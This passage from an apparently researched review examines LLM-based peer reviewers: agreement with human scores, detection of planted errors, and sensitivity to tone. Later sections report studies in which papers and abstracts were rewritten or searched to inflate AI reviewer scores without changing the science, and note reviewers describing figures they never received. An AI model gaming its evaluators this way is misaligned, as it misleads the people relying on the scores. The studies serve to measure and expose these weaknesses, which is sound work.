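The choice of papers matters because a correlation grows when the papers differ more in quality. Li and colleagues used 50 rejected papers with scores of 1 to 4 and 50 accepted papers with scores of 6 to 9, which left out the borderline papers that are hard to judge. If leaving out these papers makes the human scores *u* times as spread out, a correlation of *r* among all papers becomes *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²). For example, if the spread is 1.5 times as large, a correlation of 0.36 becomes 0.50. Li and colleagues also report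 73.7% accuracy, which is higher than the Automated Reviewer's 66–69%, but the Automated Reviewer had to judge borderline papers too.

The opposite happens at NeurIPS and ICML, which publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. Teo and colleagues suggest that authors agree more often when their paper came close to acceptance. The weakest papers would then be missing, which would lower the correlation. This may be why the Automated Reviewer did best on ICLR, which publishes everything. But with about 100 papers per conference, the gap between 0.54 and 0.33 could be due to chance.

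The choice of model affects the results, and differences in the sampled papers don't fully explain this. GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama 4 reviewed the same 50 papers with the same procedure, and only GPT-5 detected any clear signal. Li and colleagues built their committee on an existing system, AgentReview, and got a correlation of 0.50 with DeepSeek-R1. Teo and colleagues ran AgentReview with an OpenAI model on other ICLR 2025 papers and got 0.20. The missing borderline papers would account for some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

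Agreement with human reviewers also depends on the prompt. Hatzel and colleagues tested six models with five prompts each on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review. Correlations ranged across models from 0.17 to 0.28 when averaged over the prompts, and from 0.29 to 0.39 with each model's best prompt. No prompt was best for every model, so a developer can't assume that one that worked elsewhere will be the best choice. The best-prompt correlations are also inflated because the prompts were selected after seeing the results.

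Hatzel and colleagues compared each machine score with the closest human score, which makes agreement look higher than it is. It is therefore hard to conclude much from Qwen3.6-35B's average of 0.28 being slightly above the 0.26 between humans. Agreement again depended on which papers were sampled. With its best prompt, the same Qwen model reached 0.39 across all papers but only 0.25 among the accepted ones and 0.19 among the rejected ones.

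Hatzel and colleagues also measured the size of the errors. Always guessing 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 missed the average human score by 0.68 points. The best combination of model and prompt missed by 0.65, and every model's error, averaged over the five prompts, was larger than that of the constant guess. The models rank papers somewhat sensibly but place them poorly on the scale.

Individual verdicts are also inconsistent. Running the same model with the same prompt three times gave at least two different scores for 40.5% of papers, and for 22.1% the scores were more than half a point apart. This variation is hard to see in a correlation over hundreds of papers, but it directly affects a pipeline that judges each paper on a single review.

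### Accepted papers, posters and talks

Some of these models also scored papers far too high. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.1, while the human reviewers averaged 4.3. On the ICLR form a 6 means "marginally above the acceptance threshold", so a conference that took these scores at face value would accept most papers.

LLM reviewers don't always inflate scores. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview score 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, matched by topic: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted for oral presentation. They removed any sign of the decision from the PDFs. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored the rejected and poster papers at about the human level, while Gemini scored all three groups too high.

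| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers clearly higher scores than rejected ones. None separated posters from talks, while the human scores did so easily. The statistics fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers much better than the stated 200 and 100. If the smaller numbers are right, the AUC for telling accepted from rejected papers is 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the human average.

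The failure to distinguish posters from talks is less serious than it sounds. The human scores had an advantage, because the area chairs read those same reviews before deciding which papers deserved a talk. New human reviewers might have failed too, given how little the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed about talks. Whether a model can recognize an outstanding paper matters for a pipeline meant to produce one, but selection for a talk is too noisy a measure to test this.

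Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received at least one human review and at least one that Pangram classed as AI-generated. The average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.82, and the average AI score with an AUC of 0.71. The area chairs had seen both kinds of review, so neither prediction is independent of the outcome. They may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, which would favor the human scores. Averaging also explains part of the gap, since some papers had only one AI review. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.80 for human scores and 0.75 for AI scores.

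### Does the agreement carry over to machine-written papers?

The conferences in these comparisons judged ordinary submissions, presumably nearly all of them human research. Quality control in a pipeline depends on whether its reviewer is right about the pipeline's own papers, and there is little direct evidence on that.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI Scientist papers to an ICLR workshop that accepted about 70% of submissions. Human reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance, but the other two fell short. The Automated Reviewer, with its usual prompt, rated all three below the bar for a main conference. The team's own researchers also thought that none was good enough for the main ICLR conference.

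All three verdicts were correct, but a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have got them right. To reproduce the workshop's decisions, the team had to rewrite the prompt for a workshop standard. The Automated Reviewer then placed the successful paper above the bar and, by implication, the other two below it. A random ranking of the three papers would have put the successful one first a third of the time. The result is even weaker evidence if the team adjusted the prompt after learning which paper had succeeded.

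The pipeline's earlier, template-based papers provide a little informal evidence of agreement with human judgment. The developers read them and thought Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the best ones, followed by GPT-4o, and the Automated Reviewer's average scores put the two models in the same order. This suggests that the reviewer can compare batches of machine-written papers when the differences are fairly large. It is little evidence that the reviewer can judge single papers, and the developers weren't independent judges.

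Automated and human reviewers may also agree less on machine-written papers. In a human paper, a thorough experimental section and a careful discussion of limitations are decent evidence of careful work, because the people who wrote them also ran the experiments. A language model can write those passages regardless of what happened in the experiments. Yamada and colleagues list incorrectly implemented methods and inaccurate citations among the common failures of The AI Scientist. A reviewer that reads only the text will struggle to notice the implementation errors, and its record on human papers doesn't show how often it would catch them.

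A proper test would need people to review, blind, a few hundred machine-written papers that had not been hand-picked. In the meantime, the simulation by Li and colleagues is a reason for caution. Their committee's scores followed human scores fairly well on human-written papers, but it rated machine-written papers above human ones, although human judges had no such preference.

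## Do automated reviews find the real flaws in a paper?

Automated reviewers find many real flaws, and experts rate most of their criticisms as correct. But they also miss many flaws and often treat small problems as serious. In tests with planted errors, they find between 17% and more than 95% of the errors, depending on the model and the test. Their comments are therefore more useful for revising a paper than for automatically deciding which papers to keep.

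Agreement with human verdicts is weak evidence that an automated reviewer finds a paper's real flaws. Two reviewers can reject the same paper for different reasons, and one of those reasons may be wrong.

### Two ways to test the content of a review

One way to test automated reviews is to have experts judge each criticism separately. This measures something close to precision, the share of criticisms that are right. It works on real flaws in real papers, and it can expose subtle failings in a review, such as a demand that no specialist would make. But it can't count flaws that nobody mentioned, so a fatal error that every reviewer overlooks doesn't affect the ratings.

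The other way is to plant known errors in a paper and count how many the review mentions. This measures recall only for the planted errors, which may not resemble the ones researchers make. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for example, tests for unsupported citations, wrong mathematics or numbers, and internal contradictions. It leaves out novelty, missing controls and the adequacy of the experiments, which generally have no clear right answer. Each altered paper contains four errors, so a blatant one might draw attention away from a subtle one.

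These tests also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer that complained about every sentence would find every planted error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* counts them by running reviewers on papers without planted errors, but it is hard to be sure that a complaint about an unaltered paper is false. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, a Stanford-led team used an AI tool to look for objective errors in NeurIPS papers and found an average of 5.9 per paper in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Some of those may be false alarms too, but if the figure is even roughly right, most papers without planted errors still contain real ones.

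### Expert ratings of single criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the first design in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The papers come from the physical, biological and health sciences, which is useful because most studies of automated reviewers use machine learning papers.

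For each paper, the team took up to three of the journal's human reviews and added one each from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models read the version the authors had posted before review. They worked as agents that could open the supplementary files and code, run commands and search the web, except for the publisher's site. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper.

The scientists asked up to three questions about every criticism:

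1. Is it correct? The problem has to exist in the paper, and the reviewer has to state it clearly.
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it received the best answer to all three questions. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

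| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated human on the combined measure by a statistically significant margin, and the other two models were about level with that human. This is impressive, since the top-rated human is the best of about three. But GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear nearly twice as often as that human's (14% against 8%). It scored higher overall mainly because its correct criticisms were more important.

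The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for them. A reviewer who can make only five criticisms will tend to use them on big problems. Human reviewers made about nine each on average and had no reason to leave out the small ones. The limit also meant that GPT-5.2 made fewer good criticisms than the top-rated humans, even though a higher share of its criticisms were good. The top-rated humans earned 544 fully positive ratings in total and GPT-5.2 earned 259, so an author who received only the GPT-5.2 review would have had about half as many good points. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human 49% of the time.

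The ratings are also noisy. On 27 of the papers, two scientists rated the same criticisms. They agreed about correctness 86% of the time, but because most criticisms were rated correct, chance alone would produce agreement of about 80%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided ratings and gives 0.82. On significance, the scientists agreed just 60% of the time, and GPT-5.2's lead depends on those ratings.

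In the same study, a single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points a given human reviewer had made, compared with 26% for a second human. It raised 36% of the best human criticisms, those that were fully positive. Of the AI criticisms, 26% had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct, so the models do find real problems that human reviewers miss. However, AI reviewers overlap with each other much more than human reviewers do.

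### Accurate criticisms with the wrong weight

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of the scientists' remarks about the weaknesses of the AI reviews. The most common complaint, made in 54 remarks, was that the reviewer didn't know what is normal in the field. Another 46 said the reviewer's demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

In one case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated the criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. The criticism would have been reasonable in another field but was irrelevant here, and an automated filter that counted it as a serious flaw would have penalized the paper for following normal practice.

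Another 37 remarks concerned a simpler mistake, where the reviewer said something was missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of future air quality in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper had an equation and several lines of text on that correction. Kim and colleagues say this happens because the files can exceed what the model can hold at once, so the agent summarizes them and loses details. In a pipeline, a writing model that acted on such a comment might apply the correction twice.

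The scientists also praised the AI reviews, most often for checking statistics and methods. The models caught missing validation data and poor reporting of uncertainty that human reviewers had overlooked. Some of this work is too tedious for people to do regularly.

### Whole reviews compared side by side

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes a stronger claim for automated reviews. King and Worthington work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which runs rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before submission to a journal. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

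King and Worthington took 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers in two setups. One gave the model the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and the other gave it a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews, and former journal editors compared a small sample. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 100% of pairs, and the editors preferred it in 87% of theirs.

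The editors' judgment is the more persuasive of the two, but it comes from only three editors looking at 10 randomly chosen pairs. If each editor judged every pair, 87% is 26 judgments out of 30. Treating those as independent gives a margin of error from about 70% to 95%, but the real uncertainty is larger because three opinions on the same pair aren't independent. This result would still be surprising if editors generally preferred the human reviews. But ten papers are far too few to show that editors prefer AI reviews in every kind of research.

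GPT-5.5's unanimous preference should be discounted more heavily. King and Worthington anticipated the problem, so they chose a judge from a different company than the reviewer and rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the preference. But the Nature-family data show how far an AI judge can depart from experts. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark of 78 papers, an AI judge applying the scientists' three criteria rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as fully positive, while the scientists had rated 60% that way. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the judge's figure was 53% and the scientists' was 50%. The benchmark may have used newly written reviews, which could explain part of the difference, but probably not a gap of 29 points for one model and 3 for the other.

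A preference for one review over another also doesn't show which review found the important flaws. The comparison covered seven areas, including weaknesses, methods, sources, framing and communication. A thorough, well-organized report could win in most of them and still miss a fatal error. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims. Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they compared models with the best human reviewers. The results may differ because Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models Kim and colleagues tested, but the two teams also checked correctness in different ways. Neither result shows how many flaws the reviews missed, and King and Worthington didn't measure whether papers improved after revision.

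In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave calls King and Worthington's paper provocative but "overclaimed" and argues that it doesn't substantiate its headline claims, while accepting that the machines win reliably on basically every metric in it. Musgrave also ran the paper through Claude Opus 5.5 with King and Worthington's own prompt, and the resulting report recommended major revision. This is weak evidence against the paper, because models recommend major revision very often.

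Earlier comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written them, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Newer models probably write reviews that experienced readers prefer to most human ones. That preference doesn't show how many flaws the reviews catch, and the only direct way to measure that is to plant errors in papers.

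### How many planted errors do they find?

In 2008, researchers planted methodological errors, such as a faulty randomization procedure, in three reports of clinical trials and sent them to 607 reviewers, who found only 27% of the errors. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint in which a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models the same kind of test. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the 2008 texts, and even the weakest model found more than half.

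The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had told them to list every error, and Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, notes in the report that many may have stopped once they had a good reason to reject the paper, while a language model won't stop early. The models could also apply reporting standards that didn't exist in 2008. Their familiarity with the old texts probably doesn't explain the result, because detection reached 99% in further tests on 58 trials published in 2026.

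Clinical trials may be an easy case, because a model that has learned the standard checklist, called CONSORT, can check for much of what a sound trial report must contain. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes the checklist as a minimum set of recommendations.

Detection was lower in psychology. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 papers and tested several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An inserted mistake usually conflicts with something else in the paper, but a deletion may leave nothing that looks wrong, so the reviewer has to know what should have been there.

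*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) suggests another reason why omissions are hard to detect. Its model reviewers missed verified errors and described figures they hadn't received. A reviewer that fills in missing material is unlikely to report that it is missing. Supplying the real figures slightly raised the scores and reduced error detection.

An October 2026 study of 200 articles from leading journals found even lower rates. Reviews identified the planted flaws in 17% to 60.5% of cases, depending on the model. These tests used different models, papers and kinds of error, so their results can't be used to rank the fields by difficulty. But a developer can't assume that a model with a 96% detection rate on clinical trials will do nearly as well on the output of a machine learning pipeline.

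### Are the important errors easier to find?

For quality control, missing a wrong learning rate in an appendix matters much less than missing a contradiction of the main result. Teo and colleagues used 257 papers from five AI conferences to build a benchmark that separates these two kinds of error.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns each paper into a graph, in which the nodes are claims, pieces of evidence, methods, experimental details and theorems, with links between the ones that depend on each other.
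2. Each node gets a distance, which is the number of links between it and the nearest main claim. Main claims have distance 0.
3. The pipeline picks one node at each distance, rewrites the passage so that it contradicts the rest of the paper, and produces a new PDF. Every altered copy contains one contradiction, and there are 1,164 in all.
4. A review system reviews the copy, and OpenAI's o3 decides whether the review identified the contradiction.

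An earlier version of the procedure altered random sentences. Some were claims in the abstract and others were trivial details, but the test counted them equally.

Review systems found a larger share of the contradictions that were close to a main claim, which is encouraging because those should matter most in judging a paper. The measured rates have errors in both directions. In a check by Teo and colleagues, the o3 judge recognized only 87% of correct detections and almost never credited a detection that hadn't happened, so a measured rate of 50% would mean a true rate of about 57% (0.50 / 0.87). But planted contradictions may be easier to notice than natural ones, which would make the measured rates too high. Human raters thought that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions didn't follow coherently from the surrounding sentences.

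### Usefulness is not the same as accuracy

Conferences have started using automated reviews before these questions are settled. AAAI-26, an AI conference, added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. King and Worthington call this the largest deployment to date. The deployment shows that a conference can produce AI reviews at that scale, but it doesn't show how good the reviews are.

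Authors seem to find automated feedback useful. Qazinform reports a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, in which 35% said that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments. Authors can check a reported error against their own work, so this is decent evidence that the tool finds some real ones. The survey doesn't measure how many errors the tool missed, because the authors don't know. It also doesn't show how many false alarms they had to read through, or whether the extra experiments were necessary.

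Authors lose little if one comment in seven is wrong, because they know the paper and can dismiss a mistaken objection in a minute. A pipeline that revises its own papers has less protection, since the model that reads the comments may fail to filter out the wrong ones.

### What a pipeline's filter depends on

When an automated reviewer serves as a filter, its useful comments matter only if they change the decision. How well it filters depends on whether it detects serious flaws and can tell them from minor ones.

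Suppose an automated reviewer screens 100 papers, half of which have one disqualifying flaw, and discards every paper in which it finds that flaw but no sound papers. If it detects 60.5% of the flaws, about 20 flawed papers remain alongside the 50 sound ones, so 28% of the remaining papers are flawed. If it detects only 17%, the flawed share is 45%, only slightly below the 50% with no filter. If the reviewer with the 60.5% detection rate also discards half of the sound papers because it exaggerates small problems, its flawed share rises from 28% to 44%.

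Papers with several serious flaws are easier to catch, because the reviewer needs to find only one. With three flaws and a 60.5% chance of finding each, the reviewer would catch 94% of such papers if the chances were independent. The chances probably aren't independent, since a model that misses one omission is likely to miss others.

The evidence on severity is discouraging. In the study of 200 articles from leading journals, 75.6% of the model reviews asked for major revision or rejection. Some published articles surely deserve more work, but a verdict this common does little to separate good papers from bad. The Automated Reviewer is too lenient instead, but being lenient or harsh does not make a reviewer better at recognizing which flaws matter.

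Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, found that language models could list most of the concerns human reviewers raised about a paper, but had trouble picking them out from the rest. The models generated a pool of 256 possible concerns about each paper in a set of ICLR 2026 submissions. The pools covered 79% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, weighted by severity. Somebody who already knew the human reviews could have cut each pool to 32 concerns without losing any of that coverage. Selection methods that saw only the paper kept just 40–44%. This test treats the human reviewers' concerns as the right ones, but some of the discarded concerns may also have been valid.

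Models also seem better at judging whether a paper is correct than whether it is important. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from two finance meetings in 2024 and then checked which ones the top three finance journals published over the next two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after allowing for the authors' reputations. All of that predictive power came from the model's judgments of correctness and exposition. Its judgments of originality and significance added none, and GPT-5 showed the same split. The high significance ratings in the Nature-family study are consistent with this, because they were about whether fixing a problem would improve the paper, not whether the paper itself was important.

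Most of these tests concern flaws that a careful reader could find in the text, so they leave out many coding errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of two automated research systems. Reviewers in the audit were right 53.7% of the time when they had only the manuscript, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when they also had records of the work.

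## Do polish, length and a confident tone raise the score?

Tone affects automated reviewers' scores, but more sophisticated English makes almost no difference. Papers that stress their results or claim novelty firmly score over half a point higher on a ten-point scale than cautious versions of the same papers. Much of that gap exists because cautious wording lowers the score. Longer papers also tend to score higher, but that evidence is only correlational.

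### Testing the wording alone

Strong papers often have confident prose, so a correlation between tone and score across different papers is weak evidence that tone raises the score. Experiments on style bias therefore use content-preserving rewriting, in which a language model changes a paper's style but keeps its methods, data and claims. The researchers then compare the scores of the two versions.

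The main difficulty is that a clearer paper deserves a higher presentation score. Researchers therefore check whether the soundness score changes too, since rewording can't make an experiment sounder. This check isn't perfect, because a clear explanation can help a reviewer see that a method is valid. Some researchers also rewrite each paper in two opposite directions, so that any general effect of machine rewriting applies to both versions.

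It is also hard to keep the content the same. Three studies from 2026 handle this differently:

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had models edit the papers' source files. A program checked that citations, figure files, code and bibliography were intact, but only the instructions to the rewriting model protected the reported numbers and findings.
- Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, used automatic measures of similarity. On AlignScore, which rates factual consistency from 0 to 1, their rewrites averaged between 0.90 and 0.98. Depending on the style, 57–80% of matched sentences stayed exactly the same.
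- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract and left the rest of the paper alone.

These checks can't fully separate tone from content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues demonstrate their rewriting on passages from their own paper. The original says that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content", while the confident version says that it "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a claim of success. In the hedged version, the researchers "attempt to assess" something that they evaluated in the original. A careful human reviewer might reasonably react to these differences.

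### Six kinds of rhetoric

The experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues is the most detailed. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human scores, and varied six features of the writing one at a time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in both directions for every feature, which gave 2,880 versions. Another 1,200 versions combined features or went through several rounds, bringing the total to 4,200 manuscripts with the originals. Five models reviewed them under a standard prompt and a strict one.

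The table shows the average change from the original's score, across both rewriting models, all five reviewers and both prompts.

| Feature | Bolder or more elaborate version | Change | More cautious or plainer version | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | stresses favorable comparisons | +0.29 | plays them down | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty | asserts claims firmly | +0.19 | asserts them cautiously | −0.35 | 0.54 |
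| Scope | frames findings broadly | +0.14 | ties them to the settings tested | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | lists them prominently | +0.19 | works them into the text | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | more formal | +0.14 | plainer | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | more sophisticated | +0.02 | simpler | +0.01 | 0.01 |

For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowers the score about twice as much as bold wording raises it. This is worrying for quality control, because limiting a claim to the settings in which it was tested is usually good scientific practice. The evidence and novelty rewrites also changed the scores for contribution and soundness more than the score for presentation.

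The half-point gap is about as large as the variation between GPT-5.5's repeated reviews of the same paper, which had a standard deviation of 0.48 in a separate test by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. Averaging several reviews reduces that variation but not a bias towards bold writing. The gap also affects decisions, since stressing the evidence instead of playing it down raised the chance of a score of 6 or more by 13 percentage points.

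The reviewers differed in how they scored rewrites in general. Claude Sonnet 5 scored most rewrites below the originals, whether they were bolder or more cautious, although it still scored the bolder versions higher than the cautious ones. It was also unpredictable which papers gained, as the effects on individual papers under the two prompts had a correlation of only 0.08.

Telling the reviewer to ignore style didn't remove its sensitivity to rhetoric. The strict prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the gap for evidence was larger under the strict prompt (0.72) than under the standard one (0.46). Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the strict prompt made reviewers harsher without consistently changing their sensitivity to wording.

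### Why low scores rose and high scores fell

Papers with low original scores tended to gain from rewriting, and papers with high ones tended to lose. It would be easy to conclude that weak papers benefit most from rhetoric, but the data don't support that. Li, Wang and colleagues also made versions that applied all six bolder styles at once, and the average change in score depends on how the papers are grouped:

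| Original score | Grouped by the automated reviewer's score | Grouped by the human score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4–5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6–7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8–10 | −0.88 | +0.20 (fewer than five papers) |

If weak papers really gained much more, the human grouping should show a steep decline too. It shows only a slight one.

Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation, and Li, Wang and colleagues mention it as a possible cause along with the limits of the scale. Because any single score is partly luck, papers that received a 3 would on average score higher in a second review even if unchanged. Rewrites that played down the evidence also raised scores in the lowest band, which fits this explanation well. Reviewing every unaltered original a second time would show how much of the pattern rhetoric could explain.

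### Repeated and guided rewriting

Applying all six bolder styles together worked with only one of the two rewriting models. Claude Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.29 points under the standard prompt, and GPT-5.5's gained 0.02. A second round of rewriting raised Claude Opus 4.8's gain to 0.41 and a third added little, while GPT-5.5's gain reached only 0.08 after three rounds.

Feedback from a reviewer didn't reliably help either. In this test, the rewriting model reviewed its own first rewrite and then used that review to revise the paper. The resulting papers scored 0.01 to 0.07 points lower than those from a second round without feedback. Feedback may still be useful to an author, because the rewriting model could change only the text and couldn't run another experiment if the review requested one. It was also instructed to tone down anything the review identified as overstated. A later section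 covers the different case of systems that repeatedly revise whole papers against a reviewer's scores.

### Changing only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewriting the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of a conference paper, raises the score from an automated reviewer. They used 80 rejected papers, half of them human-written submissions to ICLR 2025 and half AI-generated submissions to Agents4Science, a conference that allows machine-written work. A model produced alternative abstracts, and a search kept the ones that the reviewer scored highest. One strategy preserved the abstract's meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the paper's contribution.

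Each paper received eight reviews with its original abstract and eight with the new one. The best of the three strategies produced a statistically significant increase in score for about 38% of papers. Among those papers, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

If a paper counts as a success when any of the three strategies works, up to 14% of papers would succeed even if the strategies had no real effect, because each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck (1 − 0.95³ = 0.14). The observed 38% is well above that. The point gains cover only the successful papers. If the other papers' scores didn't change, the average gain over all papers would be about 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini, much closer to the gain in the rhetoric experiment.

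Scores for soundness and for contribution, which covers a paper's originality and importance, rose more than the presentation score did. This is the clearest sign of bias, since the experiments and their description in the body of the paper were unchanged. Even the exaggerated abstracts raised scores, although a reviewer who compared them with the results should have marked some of them down.

Abstracts that inflated scores with one model or prompt often did so with others, though at a lower rate. The effect was weaker on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*. Scores rose significantly for 20% of them with Gemini 3 Flash and for only 5% with GPT-5.4 Mini. That 5% is one paper, the number expected by chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the abstract has less influence in a longer paper. Another possible explanation is that these papers had already passed peer review, since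 papers with higher initial scores were harder to inflate in the main test.

### Confident and hedged claims

Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in a confident version and a hedged one, then had six models review both. All six favored the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored them most, scoring the confident version higher for 40% of papers and lower for 6%. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it would have accepted 21% of papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their hedged version.

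All six reviewers also gave the confident versions higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence. Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe this as rewarding confident rhetoric, but the scores of the original papers suggest that the reviewers were mainly penalizing hedges:

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
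| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

On average, the confident versions scored 0.10 points below the originals and the hedged versions 0.50 below. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. Part of the loss may have occurred because the rewriting model was instructed to delete every reference to an appendix, which could make the rewritten papers look less thorough.

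The hedged versions were also extreme. They had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. In a 7,500-word paper, that is about 100 hedges instead of the original 11. Ordinary differences in caution between authors are presumably much smaller, and so is their effect on scores.

A follow-up test changed hedges and boosters separately. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three models tested, while removing boosters affected scores only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But adding boosters to the hedged versions also lowered scores. A program inserted the words using dictionaries and simple rules, so clumsy sentences may explain some of both drops.

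Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the model whose scores came closest to human scores on the original papers, so agreement with human reviewers does not protect against this bias. A pipeline that picks the highest-scoring of several write-ups would tend to pick one that hedges less, even if a more cautious one described the results better.

### Does better English help?

The same experiment included versions in the style of native and non-native English writers. Both were grammatical, but the native style had a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences. None of the six reviewers showed a significant preference in overall score. Four gave the native style slightly higher marks for clarity, a score that should reflect differences in writing. To check that the test could detect a bias, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to put substantial weight on style, and four of the six then showed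 a clear preference for the native versions.

This agrees with the rhetoric experiment, in which vocabulary and syntax had almost no effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that their most successful abstracts were slightly less fluent than the originals, measured by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

In the simulation by Li, Gu and colleagues, however, the average score of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when a language model polished 40% of the text. Machine polishing can change emphasis and tone as well as fluency. It also makes the text more like the reviewer's own prose, which may bias the score, as the next section discusses.

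### Length

Concern about length goes back to research on chatbots. Li, Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work showing that an answer's length could substantially change how often an automated judge preferred it. That result was about short answers, and the later evidence on research papers is weaker because the papers compared differ in more than length.

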